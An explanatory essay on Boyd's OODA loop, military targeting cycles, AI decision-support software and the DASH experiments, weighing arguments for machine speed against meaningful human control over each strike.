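# Human decisions under time pressure: the OODA loop and its ethically critical points

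## The OODA loop and how machines shorten it

The OODA loop is a model of how people and organisations make decisions against an opponent. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, described decision-making as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with feedback between the phases. Each action changes the situation, and the next round of observation starts from there. Boyd's ideas probably influenced the US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* of 1989, as Raska (2025) recounts in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. Officers now commonly use the term as shorthand for deciding faster than the enemy.

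For most of that history, people did the slow work of the first two phases themselves. They flew reconnaissance, translated intercepted radio traffic, compared photographs and argued about what the other side was doing. Software now does much of this in minutes or seconds. The person who approves a strike still reads and thinks no faster than before, so the human decision is becoming the slowest step in the cycle, which gives commanders a reason to shorten it. This is morally difficult because some steps are ethically critical points, where a choice largely fixes who may be harmed and an error is hard to correct.

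### From air combat to a theory of decision

Boyd flew in Korea briefly at the very end of the war, then spent six years teaching and studying air tactics at the Fighter Weapons School. His biographer, Grant Hammond, recounts this in the introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), the posthumous edition of Boyd's briefings. Boyd had a standing 40-dollar bet that he could start with any opponent on his tail and be in position for a kill within 40 seconds, and he never lost. Later, he and the mathematician Tom Christie developed Energy-Maneuverability theory, which compared what American and Soviet fighters could do at different speeds, altitudes and G-forces. He concluded that a pilot needs an aircraft that can lose and regain energy quickly while out-turning its opponent, because it can then switch from one manoeuvre to the next before the opponent has adjusted to the last.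 Boyd called these switches "fast transients".

After retiring in 1975, Boyd turned the idea into a general account of war. His talk "Patterns of Conflict" grew from 90 minutes to more than four hours. In it he advised commanders to work at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, to get inside the adversary's loop. He saw the advantage as mainly psychological. An opponent who is one step behind keeps reacting to a situation that has already passed, his picture of events becomes wrong, and he grows confused and then disordered. Boyd's examples were the German blitzkrieg against the French and their Maginot Line in 1940, the American F-86 against the MiG-15 over Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976, presumably the hostage rescue at Entebbe. He recommended both compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's. Surprise or deception can slow the adversary without anyone on one's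 own side moving faster.

Boyd set out the theory of knowledge behind the OODA loop in "Destruction and Creation", a short essay dated 3 September 1976 and one of his few pieces of continuous prose. He argued that people form the mental concepts they need for decisions by breaking familiar wholes into parts, which he called destructive deduction, and then joining parts from different wholes into something new, which he called creative induction. A later briefing illustrates this with a snowmobile, which combines a skier's skis, a boat's outboard motor, a bicycle's handlebars and a toy tank's rubber treads, all separated from their original wholes.

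Boyd argued that once a concept works, people stop looking for alternatives and only refine it from within. Mismatches with reality then build up until people break the concept apart and build another. For support he cited Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics. He applied these ideas loosely, since Gödel's theorems are about formal arithmetic and imply nothing about an intelligence staff. But his practical point doesn't depend on them. If nobody checks a picture of the enemy against outside information, it will go wrong, and the people who hold it will be slow to notice.

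### The four phases and Boyd's own diagram

In an imagined case, an officer in the observation phase watches drone video of a pickup truck beside a line of trees, with something long in the back. In orientation, the officer interprets what the video shows, including whether the object is a rocket rail or an irrigation pipe. That judgment depends partly on the quality of the image, but also on where last week's rockets came from, what farmers in the district carry at that time of year, and whether the officer has lost friends to a truck like this one. Decision is the choice to strike, keep watching or leave the truck alone. Action carries out that choice, and the next minutes of video give some evidence of what the truck was.

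Boyd had used the phrase "OODA loop" since at least the mid-1970s without writing down what it meant. According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, published on Slightly East of New, a website about his work, he still described a straight sequence from observing to acting as late as 1989. He sketched the loop only when he needed a drawing for his last briefing, "The Essence of Winning and Losing", four slides dated 28 June 1995. A printing fault cut off part of the diagram in the 2018 edition of his work, but Air University Press's *Errata* has the complete version. In it, orientation contains genetic heritage, cultural traditions, previous experiences, new information, and a process of analysis and synthesis that works on the other four. The remaining phases are single boxes, with "hypothesis" in brackets for decision and "test" for action.

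Those two words describe science better than they describe killing. A pilot who misjudges a turn learns from the result and turns again. If the officer strikes the truck and it was carrying pipe, the feedback will improve the next judgment but won't help the driver.

In Boyd's sketch of the OODA loop, feedback arrows run from decision and action back to observation. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, published by Slightly East of New, describes two further arrows, labelled "implicit guidance and control", which run from orientation directly to observation and to action. The arrow to observation means that people's existing picture of a situation guides where they look. The arrow to action means that a practised person can recognise a situation and act on it without a separate decision. Boyd's model therefore sometimes leaves out the decision step, which is where most discussion of human control puts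 the human.

The popular version of the loop is a circle of four equal steps. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, contrasts this "simple" loop with the "real" one and argues that it loses what mattered most to Boyd. The record mostly supports him. In a 1980s briefing, "Organic Design for Command and Control", Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Still, Boyd himself taught the plain sequence for years, so the armies that learned it that way did not invent it. Johnson also reports harsher objections that the loop is of little use above the level of air combat, that its scientific trappings are pseudoscience, and that no evidence could falsify it. He replies that Boyd meant the loop as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a tested theory. On that reading, the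 loop is useful for working out who does what in a decision and when, but much less useful for predicting who will win.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries use a more bureaucratic loop for attacks, called targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each, given the commander's objectives and the forces available. Deliberate targeting applies when there is time to include the target in a plan, while dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late for the plan and planned targets that have to change. The hardest cases are time-sensitive targets, which need an immediate response because they are fleeting or dangerous. These categories depend on time and have little to do with whether the target moves. A bridge, for example, becomes time-sensitive if enemy troops are about to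 cross it.

The sequence from finding a target to assessing the strike is called the targeting cycle, or kill chain, and is usually summarized as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Staff detect a possible target, determine its position and identity, keep it in view, choose a weapon and obtain approval, strike, and then establish what the strike did. The formula grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that by 2025 it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" every moving object on the planet. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). The U.S. Department of Defense's joint doctrine (2018) illustrates dynamic targeting with a diagram for each step from find to engage.

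*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike on Baghdad that shows how time is divided within such a chain. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a neighbourhood of the city. A B-1 bomber received orders to divert there at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. its bombs had left a large crater. About 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the aircraft received its new orders, and flying and bombing took at most 12. The chain had worked quickly, but the report was wrong or out of date. The bombs killed civilians, and American soldiers captured Saddam alive that December.

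Boyd's phases map roughly onto the targeting cycle. Finding and tracking are mostly observation. Fixing is largely orientation, since it includes establishing what the object is. The step called "target" covers the decision, "engage" is action, and "assess" is observation again, now of the results. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (NATO, 2016, since superseded) shows why the borders between these steps matter. For dynamic targeting, Italy placed positive identification, the confirmation that a target is what the attacker takes it to be, in the fix step. On that view, the target's identity is settled before the step at which a commander formally decides.

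### What software does in each phase

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their rules by hand. Developers now train them on large amounts of data. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), these systems contribute mainly to observing and orienting, but also to deciding, where they generate and rank courses of action (proposed plans that assign forces and weapons to a task). The table lists the phases alongside the targeting steps and the work that software now does or that its makers advertise.

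| Phase | Targeting steps | Work for software |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Find, track, assess | Detecting vehicles, weapons and people in images; transcribing and translating intercepted speech |
| Orient | Fix | Fusing reports from many sensors into one picture; scoring people or buildings as possible targets |
| Decide | Target | Ranking targets; proposing and comparing courses of action |
| Act | Engage | Steering a munition in its last moments; in an autonomous weapon, selecting the target as well |

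For example, the American company Primer markets a system that filters music and other noise out of intercepted audio, translates Russian speech into English and summarizes it in a few bullet points. MetaConstellation, from Palantir, also an American company, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts, alerts users when conditions they have set are met, and answers questions in plain English. Israel's Gospel system locates buildings, tunnels and other structures as potential targets. Another Israeli system, Lavender, combines patterns of phone use, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack.

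Most public information about Primer and MetaConstellation comes from the companies' own marketing, which Wood and colleagues think journalists often repeat without scrutiny. Information about Lavender comes mainly from reporters who interviewed Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a lethal action, and has compared the software to a glorified spreadsheet. But a risk score is a judgment about who someone is, so producing one is part of orientation even if a spreadsheet does it.

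Unlike a decision-support system, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Such weapons have existed for decades. Wood and colleagues include anti-radar missiles such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, and note that newer designs use machine learning for the same task. They think the concern with a narrow autonomous weapon is mainly whether it is reliable and hits the right targets, whereas with a decision-support system, people may be tempted to hand over the weighing of who might live or die while keeping the formal decision.

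"Last-mile" autonomy, which Ukrainian firms sell to counter Russian jamming, lies between the two. A pilot flies the drone, and if the radio link fails near the end, software completes the attack. The software then handles the last part of acting, but the choice of target may still have been entirely human.

Raska sorts the same developments by period. He calls today's loop "technology-augmented", meaning that people use software aids to decide and only time-sensitive cases such as missile defence are partly automated. He places the stage at which machines decide, with limited human oversight, in the future. This division may be too tidy, since anti-radar missiles were selecting their targets long before anyone spoke of an AI-driven loop, but it does fit the investment in targeting software, most of which has so far gone into the first half of the loop.

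### A worked example

The effect of that investment on the human decision is a matter of arithmetic. The following figures are invented for illustration and describe no real system. Suppose a strike takes 120 minutes of observation, 60 of orientation, 10 for a person to decide and 10 to act:

120 + 60 + 10 + 10 = 200 minutes

The decision takes up 10 of the 200 minutes, or 5%. Now let machines cut the first two stages to one minute each:

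1 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 22 minutes

The cycle is about nine times as fast. The person still takes 10 minutes, but those minutes are now 45% of the total.

In the old cycle, halving the person's time would have saved only 5 minutes out of 200. In the new one, the same cut shortens the cycle from 22 minutes to 17, a saving of 23%. Better software for the first two stages can now save at most 2 minutes. Faster or closer weapons could trim the last 10 minutes, but flight time sets a limit, and a new missile costs much more than a new rule about approvals. Further gains must therefore come largely from cutting the person's time. Wood and colleagues foresee the same pressure in air combat, where commanders may come to see the human as a "temporal bottleneck" among autonomous aircraft.

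Machines can process each case faster, and they can also send the officer more cases. This example assumes that each stage handles one case at a time. In the old cycle a new case reached her every two hours, and she spent 10 minutes deciding it. In the new cycle the software can deliver a case every minute. She still needs 10 minutes for each, so after an hour she has decided 6 of 60. Her superiors can appoint nine more officers, let most of the cases lapse, or ask her to decide each one in a minute.

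The sums also don't show how much human review came before her 10 minutes. In the slow version, analysts had spent three hours with the material and presumably raised some doubts before it reached her, but in the fast version she may be the first person to look at it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe the person's role. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* when no person can intervene in time.

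In the example, the cycle takes 22 minutes with an officer in the loop, or 13 if she gets one minute per decision. If she moves onto the loop, she supervises during the action instead of before it, and the cycle drops to 12 minutes. Taking her out of the loop altogether saves no further time here, but it would reduce staffing and let the weapon work where jamming has cut the radio link.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" all depend on time, though only the definition of the third includes it. A supervisor with a stop button is on the loop during a 10-minute flight but out of it during a two-second engagement. The definition of "in the loop" sets no minimum time, so an officer who approves a strike after a one-second glance satisfies it.

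The law requires more than a quick look at a target. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets three duties for attackers. The core of these duties is also customary law, which binds states outside the Protocol, including the United States and Israel. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target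 is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The law's demands depend on the time available because of the word "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances of the moment. A crew with an hour to verify a target must therefore check more thoroughly than a crew with a minute.

Because "in the loop" is such a broad term, diplomats and scholars have looked for a stricter standard. Meaningful human control requires that a person have the information, time and power to make a real judgment about the use of force. Even when the officer has all three, automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite available evidence against it, can stand in the way. In the case of the truck, the officer can see irrigation pipe on her own screen and still approve the strike because the software has labelled the pipe a launcher.

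## The case for speed: let machines set the pace and people supervise

In the worked example, the officer's ten minutes took up nearly half of the cycle once the software improved. Supporters of speed conclude that she should stop approving every strike and move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". Where seconds or minutes determine who survives, they would let machines set the pace while people choose the mission, watch, and intervene if something goes wrong.

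Few advocates of speed want machines to set the pace everywhere. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, makes a careful version of the argument. It argues for leaving people in charge of most planning, intelligence analysis and logistics, and considers machine decisions only where the difference in speed between attacker and defender decides the outcome.

### Why an approval step could be fatal

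Supporters of speed argue from what the enemy is likely to do. If an opponent lets machines run all four phases of the loop, its cycle takes only as long as the computing and the weapon's flight. An army that keeps a human approval step can't match that speed by buying better software.

A simple race shows when this matters. Suppose two sides detect each other at the same moment, and whoever fires first wins. Let M be the minutes one side needs without an approval step, H the minutes its officer adds, and E the minutes the enemy needs. The approval step changes the winner only if

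M < E < M + H

With the worked example's invented figures, M is 12 minutes and H is 10, so a cycle takes 22 minutes with the officer's approval and 12 without it. If the enemy needs 15 minutes, the side that waits for its officer loses a race it would otherwise have won. If the enemy needs 30, the officer's side wins even if it waits for her, and if the enemy needs 5, her side loses either way. Supporters of speed reply that E, the enemy's time, is falling as enemies automate, and that no commander knows it in advance. Small delays also add up in a long fight. Over 132 minutes, the side with approvals completes 6 cycles and the side without them completes 11, so the slower side keeps falling further behind, as Boyd wanted an enemy to do.

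The best figures for this kind of race come from computer security. An article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025 and to a day in 2026. A defender who sends every repair to a person for review may lose the network in the meantime, and the article describes review in some such cases as "the step that ensures we lose". That remark is about networks. According to the article, strikes on people are much harder to hand over to machines, because a death can't be undone the way a bad repair often can.

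A slower loop also acts on older information. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, but less than 700 metres in one minute. During a long delay, a rocket crew may leave a farmyard and a family may come back to it. A faster strike can therefore spare civilians if the original report was right. In the 2003 strike on Baghdad, a quicker chain might have caught Saddam if he had just left, but if he was never there, it would have killed the same neighbours sooner.

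Speed can protect one's own side too. In RSIS's *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), Raska writes that Ukrainian software examines drone footage in seconds, when people might need hours, and that this often lets Ukrainian forces strike before the Russians can respond. He gives no figures for lives saved. The moral case for speed is clearest in missile defence, where waiting for human approval may kill the people being defended.

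The Cipher Brief article also objects to approvals that are only a formality. If a reviewer can't check the machine's reasoning at the required pace, her approval slows the system without making it safer. The article accepts two remedies: narrow or slow the system until she can check the reasoning, or admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly. Supporters of speed choose the second for the fastest fights.

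### Hyperwar and "super OODA loops"

The idea is older than the current generation of AI. John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur, set it out in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. People would set broad goals, and machines would make the thousands of smaller decisions needed to reach them.

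Advocates of machine speed have reasons beyond reaction time. Software doesn't tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes. Machines could also gather many weapons at one point and scatter them before the enemy sent reinforcements, letting a small force beat a larger one piece by piece.

Allen and Husain illustrate this with two imaginary naval battles. In January 2018, a cyber attack blinds an American destroyer and locks its defences. A swarm of drones follows, leaving the sailors seconds or less for each decision, and within minutes the ship cannot be saved. In May 2027, software on another destroyer stops the cyber attack within microseconds, identifies the risk of a physical attack in under a second, and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain releases a battery of autonomous interceptors with a hand gesture. Several drones get through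 and kill sailors, but the ship survives. The captain later reflects that almost every step that needed a human had endangered the ship.

Allen and Husain use the story to argue by example, and the example is an easy one. The ship is already under attack, and its interceptors destroy drones, so nobody aboard has to judge whether a target is a civilian. The captain still decides to release the interceptors, under authority his superiors gave him because the threat level had risen. The story therefore supports automatic defence against incoming weapons, under conditions people set beforehand, much better than it supports automatic attacks on people.

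Raska calls the next stage "super OODA loops", in which AI systems that sense and interpret a situation are joined to weapons that increasingly decide and act by themselves. He says "super" refers to greater scale and tempo and is not praise. Over the next two decades, he expects squadrons of uncrewed combat aircraft to coordinate their own manoeuvres while people set the limits of the mission or oversee strategy. He describes the concept as still largely theoretical, and warns that an enemy could feed false data into such a loop, which would then respond to a decoy with a strike before anyone understood why.

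### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

The US government has adopted much of the argument about competition. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued a strategy memo on 9 January in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how far an AI system does what its users intend.

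Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects", with first demonstrations due within six months. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Swarm Forge, pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. He wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

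The measures in Hegseth's memo may matter more than its slogans. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy systems and how long their operational cycles take. Hegseth also asked for measures of use and "mission impact", but the unclassified text requires no count of mistaken targets or civilian deaths. A leader who must report cycle time every month has a reason to shorten human review, and the memo leaves open who must approve a strike.

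President Trump followed it with a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum dropped several layers of review before deployment but kept the principle that humans remain accountable. It also gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which had required appropriate human judgment over the use of force. *Speed Over Caution* suggests the update might loosen the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems and keep a person in the loop for lethal ones.

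### The DASH experiments

Hegseth cites no test results for the claim that speed wins. The most detailed public figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments. In each two-week sprint in Las Vegas, military and commercial programmers built planning tools, and serving personnel tried them in simulated battles.

In the first sprint, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. With AI, they made decisions seven times as fast, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, according to the Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said machine errors were on a par with human ones. But the staff used AI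 only in the second scenario, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work unaided, then built tools to help them. The tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department rated the software's accuracy as equal to people's, and reported that in one case, one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

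Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, gave a less polished account. He told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster. But the software produced only about three times as many plans, so Claude and the official release were presumably counting different things.

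Claude also said that some of the machine plans weren't fully viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, his example is a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. A tired officer could easily miss this error, because the weapon matches the target and only the weather makes it unsuitable. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to improve, but he wanted a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

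The task was broader in DASH 3, in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel and the software had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as carrying out a long-range strike, relocating aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley (2026), writing for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best one's plans met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations, the false information that language models sometimes present as fact.

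### What the 97% measures

These results are impressive but hard to interpret, because the Air Force ran the trial and reported its own results. Henley doesn't explain who judged the plans, by what criteria, how many they scored, or whether they knew which plans came from a machine. The tools took account of risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route, so "viable" probably meant that a crew could carry out the plan with what it had.

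This compares the best machine's 97% with people's typical 48%, and picking the best machine after the test tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose seven tools each had an 85% chance of getting any plan right, and judges scored 33 plans from each. At least one tool would reach 97% by luck alone about one time in five. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even 85% is far above 48%. But a commander who buys an average tool shouldn't expect it to score 97%.

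Some of the test's conditions were also hard on people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the test, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took participants outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour for problems that spanned air, sea, space and cyberspace. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, although the group also included senior operators, as Ohlund told AFCEA, an American defence association. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so that its software could use them.

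A supporter of speed can fairly answer that war is also stressful and unfamiliar, and that if people forget their briefing in a hotel-and-casino city, they will forget more under fire. The objection that the data was prepared in advance is harder to answer, because nobody organizes the enemy's movements into a spreadsheet before a battle.

The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 therefore offers little evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

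### From a workable plan to a lawful attack

Even a perfect score would leave open the main moral question, which is whether the target was identified correctly. The DASH 2 tools started with a target that someone had already identified. Suppose the officer in the earlier example mistakes irrigation pipe for a rocket rail. The software can then match the right missile to the truck, route the aircraft correctly and leave enough fuel for the return, and so produce a viable plan to attack a civilian driver.

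Planners can check fuel and range against tables, but there is no table for deciding whether a strike beside an occupied house is proportionate. That judgment depends on how much the target matters today, who is likely to be at home, and how sure the commander is of both. The published DASH figures don't measure how well people or machines make such judgments.

Planning tools could still help an officer meet the duty of precaution, because she has a better chance of finding one that spares civilians if she has ten workable options rather than three. To help in this way, the software would have to estimate civilian harm and show her the estimate. Henley doesn't mention civilian harm among the factors that the DASH 3 tools considered.

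A later sprint came closer to legal judgment, because its designers changed the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) during the exercise. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley reports that the team tested rival tools in one shared system and measured how they affected the crew's work. She gives no figures for how well people or machines followed the changed rules.

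### Time for judgment

Proponents reasonably reply that they never meant to automate moral judgement. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who worked on the DASH programme, told Breaking Defense that AI frees people to concentrate on high-level decisions "that require moral judgement". The DASH 2 figures give this some support. The software finished almost 16 minutes before the human planners. An officer who used that time to check its ten plans would have about 95 seconds for each, which is enough to notice the cloud.

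Such checks are easier on narrow tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators can second-guess a system when they already have a good sense of what its answer should look like. This condition is sensible, but it excludes many of the cases where commanders most want help. An officer who has never handled an electronic attack can't easily tell whether the machine's plan for one is sound, and she may defer to it even when she has doubts.

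The volume of output is another difficulty. A single company's tool produced 6,000 solutions in an hour, and one person would need almost 17 hours to look through them at ten seconds each. She doesn't need to see them all, since one good plan per problem is enough. But then she depends on the software's ranking and may never see the plan she would have preferred.

The reply also conflicts with the argument from competition. A commander can use the minutes that software saves to look more closely at the target or to strike sooner, but he can't use the same minutes for both. If he gives them all to the officer, the cycle is as long as before. Commenting on DASH 2 in the Department of War release, Ohlund said that so much output would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". On that plan, the time saved goes into more strikes, each of which needs its own judgment.

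## The case for human judgment on every strike

Supporters of human judgment want a person to judge each use of force, with enough time and information to refuse it. An officer who could not refuse would only be putting her name to the machine's choice. They would therefore give the officer the minutes that software saves, and slow the system if she still couldn't keep up.

If a person had to judge every strike, some strikes would take longer and some targets would escape. Supporters accept this, partly because they expect fewer mistakes and partly because they think one person owes another that judgment before killing him.

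### What counts as control

"Meaningful human control" became a diplomatic term largely through Article 36, a British non-profit named after the article of Additional Protocol I that obliges states to review new weapons. The organisation asked what such control over individual attacks would consist of in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for the treaty forum where states discuss autonomous weapons. It argued that putting a person in or on the loop does not guarantee meaningful control. For example, that person could press a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information.

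Article 36 (2016) later derived the requirement from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't substantively control the weapon. The second premise applies equally to an officer who approves a machine's recommendations, since a weapon that fires only when a person presses the button isn't really autonomous.

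The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) moved in the same direction. Experts at its 2014 meeting recognised the importance of keeping human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what would make that control meaningful, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2014). By 2018 Kathleen Lawand, the head of its arms unit, was firmer: "Decisions to kill, injure and destroy must remain with humans" (quoted by the US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli in *The End of the Loop*, 2026).

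### Three roles, and why each takes time

Two international lawyers and a philosopher, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), give the fullest account of what the human is for in their paper *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. They argue that the person should catch failures, answer for the strike, and act as a moral agent towards the people it harms. Amoroso and Tamburrini first developed these three roles for autonomous weapons.

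An officer can catch the software's failures because people and software make different mistakes. In tests, researchers have caused image-recognition software to mistake a school bus for an ostrich, an error an officer would not make. A high accuracy score is an average over many cases, so it doesn't show whether the software is right about a particular truck. To check, the officer needs evidence other than the software's output, such as the raw video, last week's reports or a call to an observer on the ground.

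To illustrate the value of review time with invented figures, suppose software makes 1,000 strike recommendations and 50 are wrong. If an officer spends ten minutes on each, she catches 40 of the 50, and 10 mistaken strikes go ahead. If she spends ten seconds on each, she catches 5, and 45 go ahead. In both cases the log contains a human approval for every strike. The slower review takes about 167 hours and the faster one about 3, so preventing each additional mistaken strike takes less than five hours of an officer's time. Supporters of speed would also count the real targets that escaped during those hours.

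Amoroso and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear early warning. Software might detect a launch sooner, but leaders could spend all the time gained checking whether the alarm was real.

To answer for a strike, the person who approved it must give reasons for it, and she can only give reasons she had at the time. "The software flagged him" may explain why she trusted the software, but not why the driver had to die. To explain that, she must have considered what he was doing, what else might account for it, and who was near him.

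Acting as a moral agent is the hardest role to define. *Killer robots and the concept of meaningful human control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) describes part of it as "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation. Another part is restraint. The law of war often permits an attack without requiring one, so an officer may spare someone she could lawfully kill. DiNapoli thinks a human is needed on one side of a war to recognise the humanity of the other, and recalls the British and German soldiers who stopped fighting to exchange greetings at Christmas 1914.

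He also imagines an armed drone following a group of enemy fighters through a crowded street. They turn into a quieter street and in another block will reach a clearing with no civilians. The drone's software, which follows the law of war, fires in the quieter street and kills several bystanders. A person might have waited one more block. The example is weaker than it looks, because if waiting was feasible and had no military downside, the duty of precaution arguably required it, and a programmer could write that into the software. Mercy is clearer when it means giving up a military advantage, as when a soldier lets an enemy go who may fight again.

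The officer's thinking about the driver before a strike helps him only if it sometimes leads her to refuse. A sceptic who says it makes him no better off is right if she always approves, and she is unlikely to refuse if she sees only a score and has only a few seconds to decide.

Better software would reduce the need for a person to catch failures, but it wouldn't provide anyone to answer for a strike or to show mercy. If supporters of human judgment argue only from the machine's mistakes, their case may weaken as the software improves.

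### Extending control to decision-support systems

Amoroso and colleagues deny that a decision-support system automatically preserves all three roles just because it leaves the final decision to a person. An overloaded officer under pressure from superiors often can't check a recommendation or dissent from it, whether the enemy or her own side has made time short. That leaves only "a procedural façade of control". In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* to the UK Parliament, Christian Enemark similarly warned that giving AI more of a weapon system's functions, even if people keep some, might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

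Amoroso and colleagues therefore propose "extended" meaningful human control. They start from the ICRC's 2021 position paper on autonomous weapons, which doesn't use the term "meaningful human control". In their summary, the paper requires that people be able to assess whether a weapon's operation is limited to legitimate military targets, and to intervene. This presupposes limits on the duration, area and scale of the operation. The requirement is weaker than human approval of every strike, although the ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

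Amoroso and colleagues set four conditions for decision-support systems. The officer must be able to assess whether an object the software reports detecting, such as a rocket rail on a truck, is really there. She must be able to form a considered and well-informed judgment about the software's recommendation. She must be able to assess the probable consequences of acting on it, including for people nearby. And she must be able to filter the software's information and advice, which means discarding some of it.

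They don't say how many minutes this takes. In the worked example, an officer whose superiors allow her one minute per decision would have 15 seconds for each condition. A fixed minimum would be easier to enforce, but it would suit some targets badly, since an isolated radar takes less thought than a flat in an occupied building.

To make the conditions practical, Amoroso and colleagues want three things:

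- **Design.** Interfaces should slow people down at high-stakes decisions, flag likely over-reliance on the software, and present its output in a form they can interpret without overload.
- **Responsibility.** Armed forces should define who is responsible for what when they design, deploy and operate a system.
- **Training.** Officers should learn the software's limits and practise doubting it. They should also learn to notice when they accept its advice only because it matches their own stereotypes.

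A deliberate pause before a strike would, however, worsen the cycle times that Hegseth wants project leaders to report.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally held responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. Once a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either. It then seems unfair to blame them for what the machine does, and blaming the machine is pointless.

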